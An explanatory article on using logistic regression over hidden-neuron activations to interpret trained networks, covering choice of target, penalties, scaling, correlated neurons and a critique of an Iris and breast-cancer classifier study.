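# Logistic regression on the hidden neurons of a trained network, and measures of neuron efficiency

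## What does it mean to relate a hidden neuron to a network's output?

Logistic regression on hidden neurons is a way to analyse a trained neural network. The analyst runs a set of inputs through the network, records the value each hidden neuron computes for each input, and fits a standard statistical model that predicts something about the output from those values. The fitted coefficients show which neurons are associated with one answer, which with another, and which seem to add nothing. Researchers have applied the procedure to networks with a few dozen hidden neurons and to language models with millions.

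### A network with one hidden layer

A classification network takes a row of numbers and returns a probability for each of several classes. It has at least one layer of hidden neurons between its input and output. A hidden neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function to get its activation. For example, the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87.

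The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is perhaps the most common non-linear function. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Under ReLU, the unit above has an activation of 0.87. With a bias of −1, its sum would be −0.63 and its activation would be 0.

The output layer also computes weighted sums, with the hidden neurons' activations as its inputs. A neuron's outgoing weights are the factors that multiply its activation on the way to each output unit. Each output unit gets a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total of these powers. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

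AL Mohamad, Bevrani and Haydari (2024), in *Statistical Tuning of Artificial Neural Network*, trained a network of this kind on the Iris data, a classic collection of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements per flower. Their network has ten hidden neurons and three output units. Each hidden neuron has four weights and a bias, and each output unit has ten weights and a bias, which makes 50 + 33 = 83 trainable numbers in all. The network reached an accuracy of 96%. The authors then recorded the activations for flowers from the test set. Four of their rows, rounded, look like this:

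| Flower | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 | N6 | N7 | N8 | N9 | N10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.71 | 0 | 2.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.29 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 4.09 | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 2.43 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 1.29 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 2.03 | 0 | 1.94 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0 | 3.02 | 0.52 |

The exact zeros and the absence of negative values suggest that the neurons use ReLU. Some structure is visible without any statistics. In the 18 printed rows, neuron 4 is zero for seven flowers, and neuron 6 is above zero for exactly those seven. Every analysis in the following sections starts from a table like this one, with one row per input and one column per hidden neuron. The regression also needs a column for the target, which is what it has to predict.

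### Logistic regression

Suppose the target column contains only ones and zeros, and p is the probability of a one. A weighted sum of activations can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1, so the two cannot simply be equal. Logistic regression gets around this by working with the odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, or three to one. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, runs from minus infinity to plus infinity and is zero at p = 0.5. The model sets it equal to a weighted sum:

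ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the activations of k hidden neurons, and the βs are the coefficients, which the fitting procedure chooses to make the observed ones and zeros as probable as possible. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts a log-odds value z back to a probability.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, use logistic regression to predict whether a film review is favourable. Their model has six features, including the number of positive words, with a coefficient of 2.5, and the number of negative words, with a coefficient of −5.0. One example review, with three positive and two negative words, has log-odds of 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that it is favourable. One more positive word, with the other five features unchanged, would add 2.5 to the log-odds. This would multiply the odds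 by e^2.5, about 12, and raise the probability to 0.97.

Likewise, if a neuron's activation rises by one unit while all other variables in the model stay fixed, the odds of the target change by a factor of e^β. A coefficient of 0 leaves the odds unchanged, 0.69 doubles them, and −0.69 halves them. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. The factor of 12 that takes a review from 0.70 to 0.97 would take a review that starts at 0.97 only to 0.997. Raw coefficients are a poor guide to which neuron matters more, because one unit is a quarter of the range of a neuron that goes up to 4 but far more than the full range of one that never exceeds 0.1. The next section addresses this problem.

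With three or more classes there is a multinomial version, which has one set of coefficients per class and a softmax in place of the sigmoid. This is also exactly the arithmetic of the network's own output layer. Jurafsky and Martin describe a classifier with one hidden layer as a network that builds its own features and then runs multinomial logistic regression on them. Write hᵢ for the activation of hidden neuron i, uₐᵢ for its outgoing weight to class a, and cₐ for the bias of that class. The softmax denominators cancel when one probability is divided by another, and what is left is

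ln(pₐ / p_b) = (cₐ − c_b) + Σᵢ (uₐᵢ − u_bᵢ) hᵢ

The Iris network already contains one set of regression coefficients. A neuron's effect on the log-odds of one species against another is the difference between its outgoing weights to those two species' outputs. Fitting a second regression is useful when further layers separate the neurons of interest from the output, or when the target is something other than the output.

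### Three targets

The network might classify a versicolor iris as virginica. The entry for this flower is "versicolor" if the target is the true label, and "virginica" if the target is the network's own output. If the target is a behaviour, such as "makes a mistake", the entry is 1, as it is for every other misclassified flower, regardless of species. The table of activations is the same in all three cases, but the coefficients can differ a great deal.

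With the true label as the target, the regression measures how well a weighted sum of the activations can recover the correct answer. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a fixed network is called a probe. The property a probe predicts can differ from the network's own task. In an example from Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the model judges the sentiment of a text and the probe predicts parts of speech. *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks in CTR Prediction* (2018) uses the same target for both, fitting a separate logistic regression to the output of each hidden layer to predict clicks, as the network does. The paper scores each fit by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. At one stage of training, the AUROC rose from layer 1 to layer 3 and then stayed level at layer 4, and the paper concludes that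 layer 4 was less useful than the three before it. These results are about the information present in whole layers. Belinkov stresses that a probe establishes a correlation between activations and a property, and that the model may ignore that property when it computes its answer.

A regression with the network's own output as its target shows which neuron activations accompany the network's decisions, whether those decisions are right or wrong. For the last hidden layer, the outgoing weights already show how each neuron contributes to the output. For a deeper layer, the regression replaces everything between that layer and the output with one weighted sum, and this approximation may be close or crude. In an accurate network, the output is easy to confuse with the true label because the two are nearly always the same. At 96% accuracy, they differ in one row out of 25. Papers don't always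 state which target they used. AL Mohamad and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the neurons of a second network, which classifies images of breast tissue. They do not name the target, but the class counts in their results match the true labels. That network was right on about 89% of its test images, so a regression on its decisions would have had a different target value for roughly one image in nine.

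Behaviour is a different kind of target because it often depends on both the output and the truth. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put trivia questions to language models, marked each answer as correct or false, and used logistic regression to predict false answers from the contributions of the model's neurons while it produced the answer. The same word can be a correct answer to one question and a false answer to another, so the regression has to find something that false answers share across topics, though what they share is open to interpretation. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) trained a small neural network, instead of a logistic regression, to predict from a classifier's hidden activations whether the classifier would be right. The classifier was more confident on the inputs that the probe marked as likely to be classified correctly, with a higher top probability and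 less spread over the other classes. The paper takes this as support for the idea that the probe picks up uncertainty. A successful predictor of errors may therefore be detecting uncertainty, and would presumably miss errors that the classifier makes with confidence.

### One neuron or all of them

The analyst also has to choose between fitting a separate regression for each neuron, with that neuron's activation as the only explanatory variable, and fitting one joint regression on all the neurons. The two approaches can give contradictory results, even in a network with only two hidden neurons.

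Jurafsky and Martin use such a network to compute the "exclusive or" of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The first hidden neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂).

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A logistic regression of the output on h₁ alone gives a coefficient of exactly zero. The output is 1 in the middle of the range of h₁ and 0 at both ends, but a sigmoid curve cannot rise and then fall, so the best fit is a flat line at 0.5. Someone going by this coefficient would conclude that the neuron is unrelated to the output, although its outgoing weight is +1 and the network would return 0 for every input without it.

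With both neurons in the regression, the weighted sum −2 + 4h₁ − 8h₂ has the values −2, 2, 2 and −2 for the four rows. These correspond to probabilities of 0.12, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12, so all four cases fall on the right side of 0.5. Any joint regression that gets all four right must give h₁ a positive coefficient and h₂ a negative one. (Larger coefficients would fit better, without limit; the next section deals with this.) With h₂ held fixed, a higher h₁ raises the odds of a 1. The regression on h₁ alone does not show this because h₂ also rises in the last row and cancels the effect.

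The opposite disagreement, a large single coefficient and a small joint one, is probably more common in practice. In the Iris table, neuron 6 is active for exactly the seven flowers for which neuron 4 is inactive. Either neuron, by itself, separates the seven from the other eleven without error. But once neuron 4 is in the model, neuron 6 adds hardly anything to that separation, and a joint regression can give it a coefficient close to zero. Both coefficients would be correct, because the single-neuron regression measures how much the neuron helps predict the target on its own, while the joint regression measures how much it adds to all the other neurons.

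Whether neurons are fitted jointly or one at a time affects how published lists of important neurons should be read. Gao and colleagues fitted all neurons jointly, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and they interpret each remaining coefficient as its neuron's contribution to the log-odds of a false answer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined this method, and its tests indicated that the method selects representatives from clusters of correlated neurons. A zero coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is irrelevant. AL Mohamad and colleagues tested the ten neurons of the Iris network one at a time and fitted 24 neurons of the breast-tissue network jointly. Because they used each approach on a different network, their results do not show how much the two would have disagreed on the same neurons.

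### What does the neuron do, and could the network do without it?

People use these regressions to try to learn what a particular neuron does, meaning which classes or behaviours its activity favours, and whether the network could do without it. They ask the second question either because they want a smaller network or because, if the neuron can be removed, they take this as a sign that it does nothing of interest.

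The direct way to test whether a network needs a neuron is ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero, or to its mean, and measuring how the output changes. Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2019) built *NeuroX*, a software toolkit that ranks neurons by their importance, either to the model itself or to an external task, and lets the user switch them off and see how accuracy changes. They suggest that deleting the lowest-ranked neurons could shrink a model.

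A hidden neuron is redundant if an analyst can reconstruct its activation from the activations of other neurons, and removable if deleting it hardly changes the network's output. In the "exclusive or" network, h₂ is redundant because it equals ReLU(h₁ − 1) on all four inputs, but it is not removable because deleting it changes the output for the inputs 1, 1 from 0 to 2. Conversely, a neuron is removable but not redundant if its outgoing weights are all close to zero and no combination of the other neurons in its layer can reproduce its activation.

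## How is the regression fitted, and what can its coefficients tell?

Claims about what a neuron does, or whether the network needs it, often start from the neuron's regression coefficient. This coefficient depends on the target, the penalty, the scale of the activation and the other neurons in the model, and it can change a great deal while the network stays the same. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how. Their activations are h₁ and h₂, the classes are 0 and 1, and the network's log-odds for class 1 are

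2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

### The likelihood

To fit a logistic regression, software searches for the coefficients that make the observed targets most probable. Take one row of the table, with target y, and write z for the weighted sum of its activations, including the constant. The model gives the row a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) of being a one. The probability of the observed target is therefore p if y is 1 and 1 − p if y is 0. The product of these probabilities over all rows is the likelihood. Its logarithm is easier to work with because it is a sum:

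log-likelihood = Σ [ y·z − ln(1 + eᶻ) ]

For instance, a row with z = 1.5 adds −0.20 (the logarithm of 0.82) to the log-likelihood if its target is 1, and −1.70 (the logarithm of 0.18) if its target is 0.

No formula gives the best coefficients directly, so the software starts from a guess, usually zero for every coefficient, and improves it step by step. The log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. At the maximum, if there is one, the following holds for every neuron j:

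Σ (y − p)·hⱼ = 0

The prediction errors, weighted by the neuron's activation, add up to zero. If the activation is always 0 or 1, the predicted probabilities for the rows where the neuron is active add up to the number of ones in those rows.

Classification networks usually learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy, which is the same log-likelihood with a minus sign, often averaged over the rows.

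### The output layer is already a logistic regression

In the network's own output layer, a neuron's coefficient is its outgoing weight to class 1 minus its outgoing weight to class 0, and the constant is the same difference between the two biases. In the example network, h₁ might have an outgoing weight of 1.5 to class 1 and −0.5 to class 0, and h₂ might have −0.2 and 0.8, with biases of 0.3 and −0.2. The coefficients would then be 2 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, and the constant would be 0.5.

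The class probabilities depend only on the differences between a neuron's outgoing weights. Adding 10 to both outgoing weights of h₁ raises both scores by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, even though the weight to class 1 is now 11.5. A neuron can have very large outgoing weights and no effect on the answer if they are all equal.

### What each target gives

The following four inputs are enough to compare the network's probabilities and its decisions as targets. The decision is the class with the higher probability.

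| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Log-odds | Probability of class 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |

An analyst can convert the network's probabilities back to log-odds and solve for the coefficients. Input A gives the constant, 0.5. Input C has one more unit of h₂ than A and its log-odds are lower by 1, so the coefficient of h₂ is −1. Input B then gives a coefficient of 2 for h₁, and these values also match input D. Putting the probabilities into the likelihood in place of the ones and zeros gives the same three values. This is a good test of whether the recording and fitting code works, but on the last hidden layer it adds no information beyond the weights.

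The regression on this network's decisions has no best set of coefficients. The decision is 1 exactly when 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 is positive, so the network's own coefficients put all four inputs on the correct side of 0.5. The likelihood of the four decisions is 0.20 with these coefficients, 0.37 when all three are doubled, and 0.98 when they are multiplied by ten. Every further increase brings it closer to 1. The software stops when it reaches its step limit or when the improvement becomes too small to register, so the coefficients it reports depend on where it stopped. The joint regression on the "exclusive or" network had the same problem.

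Statisticians call this complete separation. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, studied when it arises. *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, a manual page for the SAS statistics package, draws on their work to distinguish three arrangements of the data. In complete separation, some weighted sum of the inputs is positive for every row whose outcome is one and negative for every row whose outcome is zero. Quasi-complete separation is the same except that the sum is exactly zero for some rows. All other data have overlap, and finite estimates exist only in that case.

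Quasi-complete separation is a particular risk with ReLU neurons because many of their activations are exactly zero. Suppose a neuron is active in only a few rows, and the target is 1 in all of them. Raising its coefficient improves the fit on those rows and doesn't affect the others, so the coefficient grows without limit even if the other neurons predict the target poorly. The estimates for a very accurate network can also grow without limit when the target is the true label. The next section shows the effect on standard errors and p-values in real data.

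Separation also affects the ratio between coefficients, because many straight lines divide A and B from C and D. The network's line is 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 = 0, but h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 = 0 also separates them and stays further from the nearest inputs. A regression with a very weak L2 penalty ends up close to this second line, which gives the two neurons coefficients of equal size, although the network gives h₁ twice the weight of h₂. When many inputs lie close to the network's boundary, there is less room for other lines, and the ratio approaches 2 to −1. With enough such inputs, a regression on decisions can therefore recover the relative sizes of the coefficients, but the penalty determines their absolute size.

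A regression on the true labels fits the output layer again. If training has minimised the cross-entropy with respect to the output layer, and the analyst uses the same inputs and no penalty, the regression returns 2, −1 and 0.5, because these numbers already maximise the likelihood. In practice, training often stops early or includes a penalty, and the analyst should use new inputs, so the coefficients can differ. Suppose the network is overconfident, and the true log-odds on new inputs are only half as large as it computes. With enough data, the regression then returns about 1, −0.5 and 0.25. For input B, the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.82 and the regression gives 0.68, but the two make the same decision for every input.

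A neuron that has no effect on the output can also get a nonzero coefficient when the regression is fitted to the true labels. Suppose a third hidden neuron has equal outgoing weights to both classes, so that it cancels out of the log-odds, but its activation helps distinguish the classes where h₁ and h₂ fail. Its coefficient is 0 when the target is the network's probabilities, but nonzero when the target is the true labels. The difference shows that the network has computed information its output layer does not use.

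### Penalties

A penalty makes large coefficients costly, so a finite best fit exists even for separated data. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, developed fast algorithms for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or a mixture of both, known as the elastic net. One formula covers all three. In the form that *Risk Assessment of Early Lung Cancer with LDCT and Health Examinations* uses for its prediction model, the software minimises

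−(1/n) Σ [ y·z − ln(1 + eᶻ) ] + λ [ (1 − α)·½ Σ βⱼ² + α Σ |βⱼ| ]

The first term is the negative average log-likelihood over n rows. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the mix of L1 and L2. Setting α = 1 gives a pure L1 penalty, α = 0 gives a pure L2 penalty, and anything in between gives an elastic net. The penalty does not apply to the constant β₀.

*Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* explains that L2 pushes a coefficient towards zero with a force proportional to its size, while L1, the penalty used in the lasso, pushes with the same force on every non-zero coefficient. The L2 force vanishes at zero, so even a slight improvement in fit moves a coefficient away from zero. Under L1, the coefficient of neuron j stays at exactly zero unless the average of (y − p)·hⱼ over the rows is larger than λ in absolute value, so L1 produces short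 lists of neurons. An L1 coefficient of zero means that the neuron would have improved the fit too little to outweigh the penalty, given the other neurons in the model and the chosen λ.

The size of a penalised coefficient can depend more on λ than on the neuron. In the smallest possible separated data set, a single neuron has an activation of 0 in the only row of class 0 and 2 in the only row of class 1. With an L2 penalty, the best coefficient is 1.6 at λ = 0.1, 3.4 at λ = 0.01 and 5.2 at λ = 0.001. Coefficients from two regressions are therefore comparable only if both regressions use the same penalty and their activations are on the same scale.

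### Rescaled neurons

ReLU has a property that makes the scale of a neuron arbitrary: multiplying its input by ten multiplies its output by ten. Suppose someone multiplies all incoming weights of the first hidden neuron, and its bias, by 10, and divides its outgoing weights by 10. Its activation is now H₁ = 10h₁, and the log-odds are

0.2H₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The two networks give identical probabilities for every possible input. But the regression coefficient of the first neuron has fallen from 2 to 0.2, and it now looks much less important than h₂. Any positive factor works in place of 10, and each neuron can have its own, so an analyst can give the raw coefficients of a ReLU layer any relative sizes without changing what the network does. (A neuron with a sigmoid function does not have this freedom, because its activation always lies between 0 and 1.)

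The standardised coefficient solves this problem. If the standard deviation of h₁ is 0.5, its standardised coefficient is 2 × 0.5 = 1. After the rescaling, the standard deviation is 5 and the raw coefficient is 0.2, so the standardised coefficient is still 1. If the standard deviation of h₂ is 3, its standardised coefficient is −3, so h₂ accounts for more of the variation in the log-odds than h₁ does, although its raw coefficient is smaller in magnitude.

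If the regression includes a penalty, the analyst has to standardise the activations before fitting it. When a neuron's activations are multiplied by ten, it needs a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 2 to have the same effect, so its L1 penalty falls to a tenth and its L2 penalty to a hundredth. On raw activations, neurons with large activations are therefore penalised less, and L1 may drop a useful neuron only because its activations are small. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, which introduced the elastic net, Zou and Hastie (2005) accordingly put all variables on a common scale before applying the penalty.

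A standardised coefficient still depends on which inputs the analyst chose. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on one input in a hundred and zero on the rest, which gives it a standard deviation of about 0.5. If its raw coefficient is 2, its standardised coefficient is about 1, the same as that of h₁. However, it adds 10 to the log-odds on the rare inputs where it is active, enough to override almost any other evidence, and nothing on the rest. Its standardised coefficient would be larger on a data set with more of those rare inputs.

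### Duplicated neurons

Now give the example network a third hidden neuron with the same incoming weights and bias as the first, so that h₃ = h₁ for every input, and set all its outgoing weights to zero. The output stays as it was. In the regression, β₁h₁ + β₃h₃ is equal to (β₁ + β₃)h₁, so the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. All the following splits fit the network's probabilities perfectly:

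| β₁ | β₃ | Sum | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | 8 | 34 |

Without a penalty, the software might return any of these rows. An L2 penalty is lowest for the equal split, so h₃, which has no effect on the output, gets the same coefficient as h₁. The L1 penalty is the same for every split in which both coefficients are positive or one is zero. That includes the row where h₃ gets everything and h₁ gets nothing, which is the exact opposite of what the network does. Which of these solutions the software returns may depend on something as trivial as the order in which it updates the coefficients. (The penalty also shrinks the sum a little below 2, and this applies to all rows alike.)

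Zou and Hastie proved that in linear regression, identical variables get identical coefficients under any strictly convex penalty, such as L2 or the elastic net, while L1 allows infinitely many equally good solutions. The same reasoning applies to logistic regression because its likelihood also depends only on the sum of the identical variables' coefficients.

Exact copies are rare in trained networks, but strongly correlated neurons are common. For these, Zou and Hastie observe that L1 tends to keep one variable from a group and drop the others, and that it makes no difference to the method which one it keeps. They also give a bound for the elastic net. Let ρ be the correlation between two standardised variables whose coefficients have the same sign, and λ₂ the strength of the L2 part. Then the difference between the two coefficients, divided by the sum of the absolute target values, is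 at most

(1/λ₂)·√(2(1 − ρ))

At a correlation of 0.5 the bound is 1/λ₂, and at 0.98 it is 0.2/λ₂. The more alike two neurons are, the closer together the elastic net keeps their coefficients. The L1 part can still set coefficients to zero, so the result is a list of groups of similar neurons. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models* found the same pattern in breast tumour data. Under the elastic net, groups of correlated variables tended to enter and leave the model together as the penalty changed, while under L1 variables entered and left abruptly.

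Predictive accuracy is a poor way to detect that L1 has arbitrarily dropped variables with real effects. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated data with seven variables, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.8. All seven had non-zero true coefficients, from 0.8 down to −0.2, so a zero for any of them was an error. L1 could pick a random subset of the four correlated variables, yet when data were scarcest its median AUROC was 0.868, compared with 0.872 for L2 and 0.862 without a penalty.

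Another limit applies when neurons outnumber rows. Zou and Hastie point out that, in linear regression, L1 keeps at most as many variables as there are rows, however many are relevant. With language models, neurons far outnumber rows. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* started from 348,160 neurons and 2,000 questions per data set, and discarded many of the questions before fitting. A short list from such a fit shows that a few neurons are enough to predict the target, not that only a few are related to it. When neurons are correlated, the sum of their standardised coefficients is usually much better determined than the individual coefficients, and an analyst can report that sum for the group.

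### Neurons that cancel noise

When a neuron has duplicates, its coefficient may be zero even though it is informative. Conversely, a neuron can have a large coefficient even though its activation is unrelated to the target.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe this problem for brain recordings, where researchers train linear classifiers on many measurement channels and then read the weights as a map of the brain. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. For neurons, this would mean h₁ = signal + noise and h₂ = noise. Computing h₁ − h₂ recovers the signal, so the best weights are proportional to 1 and −1. The two neurons get coefficients of equal size, but h₂ doesn't help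 predict the target by itself. Its average activation is the same for both classes, and a regression on h₂ alone would give it a coefficient of zero.

The network with log-odds 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 could be using h₂ to cancel noise in h₁. If h₁ is the signal plus half the noise, and h₂ is the noise, then 2h₁ − h₂ is twice the signal. Alternatively, h₂ could respond to some feature of class 0, in which case its coefficient of −1 reflects evidence against class 1. Because the coefficient is the same in both cases, an analyst has to look at h₂ by itself to tell them apart, for example by comparing its average activation in the two classes.

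In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative variable gets the larger weight. Two variables, x₁ and x₂, are normally distributed within each of two classes. The mean of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, and the mean of x₂ is 0 in both. Within each class, x₁ has a variance of 1.02, x₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best weights for x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 1 to 2. Within a class, x₂ tends to be lower when x₁ is higher, so adding 2x₂ to x₁ cancels part of the random variation in x₁. This reduces the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42, while the distance between the class means stays at 3.

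Given these figures, if both classes are equally common, x₁ alone classifies about 93% of cases correctly, and the weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ classifies about 99% correctly. If these were two hidden neurons, deleting x₂ would raise the error rate from about 1% to about 7%, although x₂ alone contains no information about the class.

Standardising reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The log-odds in this example are exactly linear, with coefficients of 7.1 for x₁ and 14.3 for x₂. Multiplying these by the variables' standard deviations, 1.81 and 0.39, gives 12.9 and 5.5. So x₂ still has more than 40% of the weight of x₁, even though x₁ contains all the class information.

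Penalties do not solve the problem either. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels each, made up of 10% signal, 60% disturbance and 30% other noise. They compared the weights of several logistic regressions with the true distribution of the signal over the channels. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. All three regressions gave large weights to a corner of the channel grid that had no signal in it. These weights were very stable across data sets and would have been significantly different from zero in a test. A small p-value or a stable coefficient is therefore not evidence that a neuron carries the signal.

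To fix this, they convert the coefficients into what they call an activation pattern. For a single target, a neuron's pattern value is proportional to the covariance between its activation and the fitted weighted sum. In the example with weights 1 and 2, the total variance of x₁ is 3.27, including the difference between the classes. The covariance of x₁ with x₁ + 2x₂ is therefore 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67. For x₂ it is −0.30 + 0.30 = 0, which is correct for a variable with no class information. In the simulation, the converted weights had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true distribution. Computing each channel's covariance with the class label separately worked about as well.

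For two classes, this covariance is proportional to the difference between a neuron's mean activation in one class and in the other. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) uses that difference to rank neurons without fitting a classifier. But covariances, like raw coefficients, depend on the scale of the activation. They also give h₁ and its unused copy h₃ the same value, because a covariance measures only how a neuron varies with the output, not whether the output depends on that neuron.

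Haufe and colleagues extend their conclusion beyond neuroimaging to any field that reads a classifier's parameters as properties of the signal. It also applies to hidden neurons, with one qualification. A weight in a brain-reading classifier belongs to the researcher's model, whereas the network itself multiplies h₂ in its last hidden layer by −1 when it computes the log-odds. The coefficient therefore correctly describes the network's arithmetic, but it would be wrong to conclude that h₂ detects class 0. For deeper layers, or when the target is the true label, the coefficient does not describe even the arithmetic.

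The problem disappears only when the activations are uncorrelated, because the pattern of standardised activations is then proportional to the coefficients. If the coefficient and the covariance have clearly different relative sizes, or different signs, correlations between neurons are affecting the result and the coefficient needs more careful interpretation.

### A short procedure

The following steps guard against most of these errors, although no regression can undo an exact duplication.

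1. *Hold out data.* Split the inputs before doing anything else, fit the regression on one part and report its AUROC on the other. Keep related inputs, such as several answers to the same question, on the same side of the split. If there are more neurons than rows, a regression without a penalty can usually separate the rows it was fitted on perfectly, even if the labels are random, so accuracy on those rows is worthless.

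2. *Standardise.* Subtract each neuron's mean and divide by its standard deviation, taking both from the fitting part only. Leave out neurons with a standard deviation of zero, such as ReLU neurons that are never active on these inputs.

3. *Check correlations.* *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* computes, for each selected neuron, its highest correlation with any neuron outside the selection, and treats values above 0.7 as a warning. Correlations between pairs can miss dependence on several neurons at once. If h₁ and h₂ are independent and have equal variance, their sum has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of them, although the two together determine it completely. Predicting each neuron from all the others by linear regression reveals such cases.

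4. *Choose a penalty for a reason.* L1 suits a search for a small set of neurons that predicts well. The elastic net is better for finding all neurons related to the target, and L2 keeps every neuron in the model. Cross-validation can set λ: split the fitting part into, say, five blocks, predict each block from a fit on the other four, and keep the λ with the best predictions. Report λ together with the coefficients. L1 selections need an additional test of whether they survive a refit on resampled data, which a later section takes up for language models.

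5. *Compare with a baseline.* If 90% of the rows belong to one class, a model that always predicts this class is right 90% of the time. A list of important neurons also needs a comparison with random neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tested rankings on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual language model. In about half of them, one type of classifier did better with randomly ordered neurons, or even with the least important neurons first, than another type did with its own ranking. High accuracy on the top-ranked neurons can therefore be due to a strong classifier and does not show that the ranking is good. They also ran a control task, in which every word type gets a random label and the classifier has to predict that label. A classifier that does well on this task can memorise words, and its accuracy on the real task is then weak evidence that the neurons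 encode the grammatical attribute.

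## What did the method show in a breast-cancer image classifier?

AL Mohamad and colleagues trained their second network to detect invasive ductal carcinoma, a common type of breast cancer, in microscope images of tissue. They fitted a logistic regression to the 24 neurons of its last hidden layer. On the test images, the regression was about as accurate as the network, and 19 of the 24 coefficients were statistically significant. The similar accuracy is unsurprising given the network's design, and the p-values depend on assumptions that these data do not meet.

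### The network and the regression

The images come from 162 women. Each image is a patch of 50 by 50 pixels from a much larger slide, labeled as cancer or no cancer. Of the 277,524 patches, 78,786 have cancer. 80% of the patches were used for training and the other 55,505 for testing.

The network has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by fully connected layers of 128, 64 and 24 neurons. All these layers use ReLU, and a softmax output layer gives the probabilities of the two classes. The network reduces the 7,500 colour values of a patch to 24 activations. The regression uses these activations as explanatory variables, and its target is apparently the true label.

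These are the results on the test patches. Precision is the share of cancer predictions that are correct, recall is the share of cancer patches the model finds, and the F-score is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.8852 | 0.774 | 0.843 | 0.807 |
| Regression on 24 neurons | 0.8861 | 0.797 | 0.804 | 0.801 |
| Always "no cancer" | 0.7156 | – | 0 | – |

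The regression makes about 50 fewer errors than the network on 55,505 patches. It misses more cancer patches (about 3,090, compared with 2,480 for the network) but raises fewer false alarms (about 3,230, compared with 3,890). This may well be worse for a cancer test, even though the accuracy is slightly higher.

Because the output layer is already a logistic regression on the same 24 activations, the method in effect refits the last step of the network. The paper describes the regression as more interpretable than the network at the same accuracy. However, the regression still needs the eight layers of weights that turn a patch into 24 activations, which are no easier to understand than before.

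The paper also compares its models with two earlier studies of breast-cancer images, but it mistakenly lists its own accuracies in the same column as the earlier studies' F-scores. Those F-scores are between 0.74 and 0.85, and the accuracies are 0.885 for the network and 0.886 for the regression. The two models' F-scores for the cancer class are about 0.80. If the earlier F-scores also refer to the cancer class, the regression matches the best result of one study and falls below four of the five results of the other.

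### How good is the fit?

The authors report a pseudo-R² of 0.772. This number compares the log-likelihood of the regression with that of a model that contains only a constant and so gives every patch the same probability of cancer:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the regression) / (log-likelihood with only a constant)

The regression has a log-likelihood of −30,142, and the constant-only model has one of about −132,000. Per patch, the regression gives the correct label a geometric-mean probability of 0.87, compared with 0.55 for the constant-only model. The pseudo-R² of 0.772 does not mean that the regression explains 77% of the variance or classifies 77% of the patches correctly. It was also calculated on the same 222,019 patches used to fit the regression.

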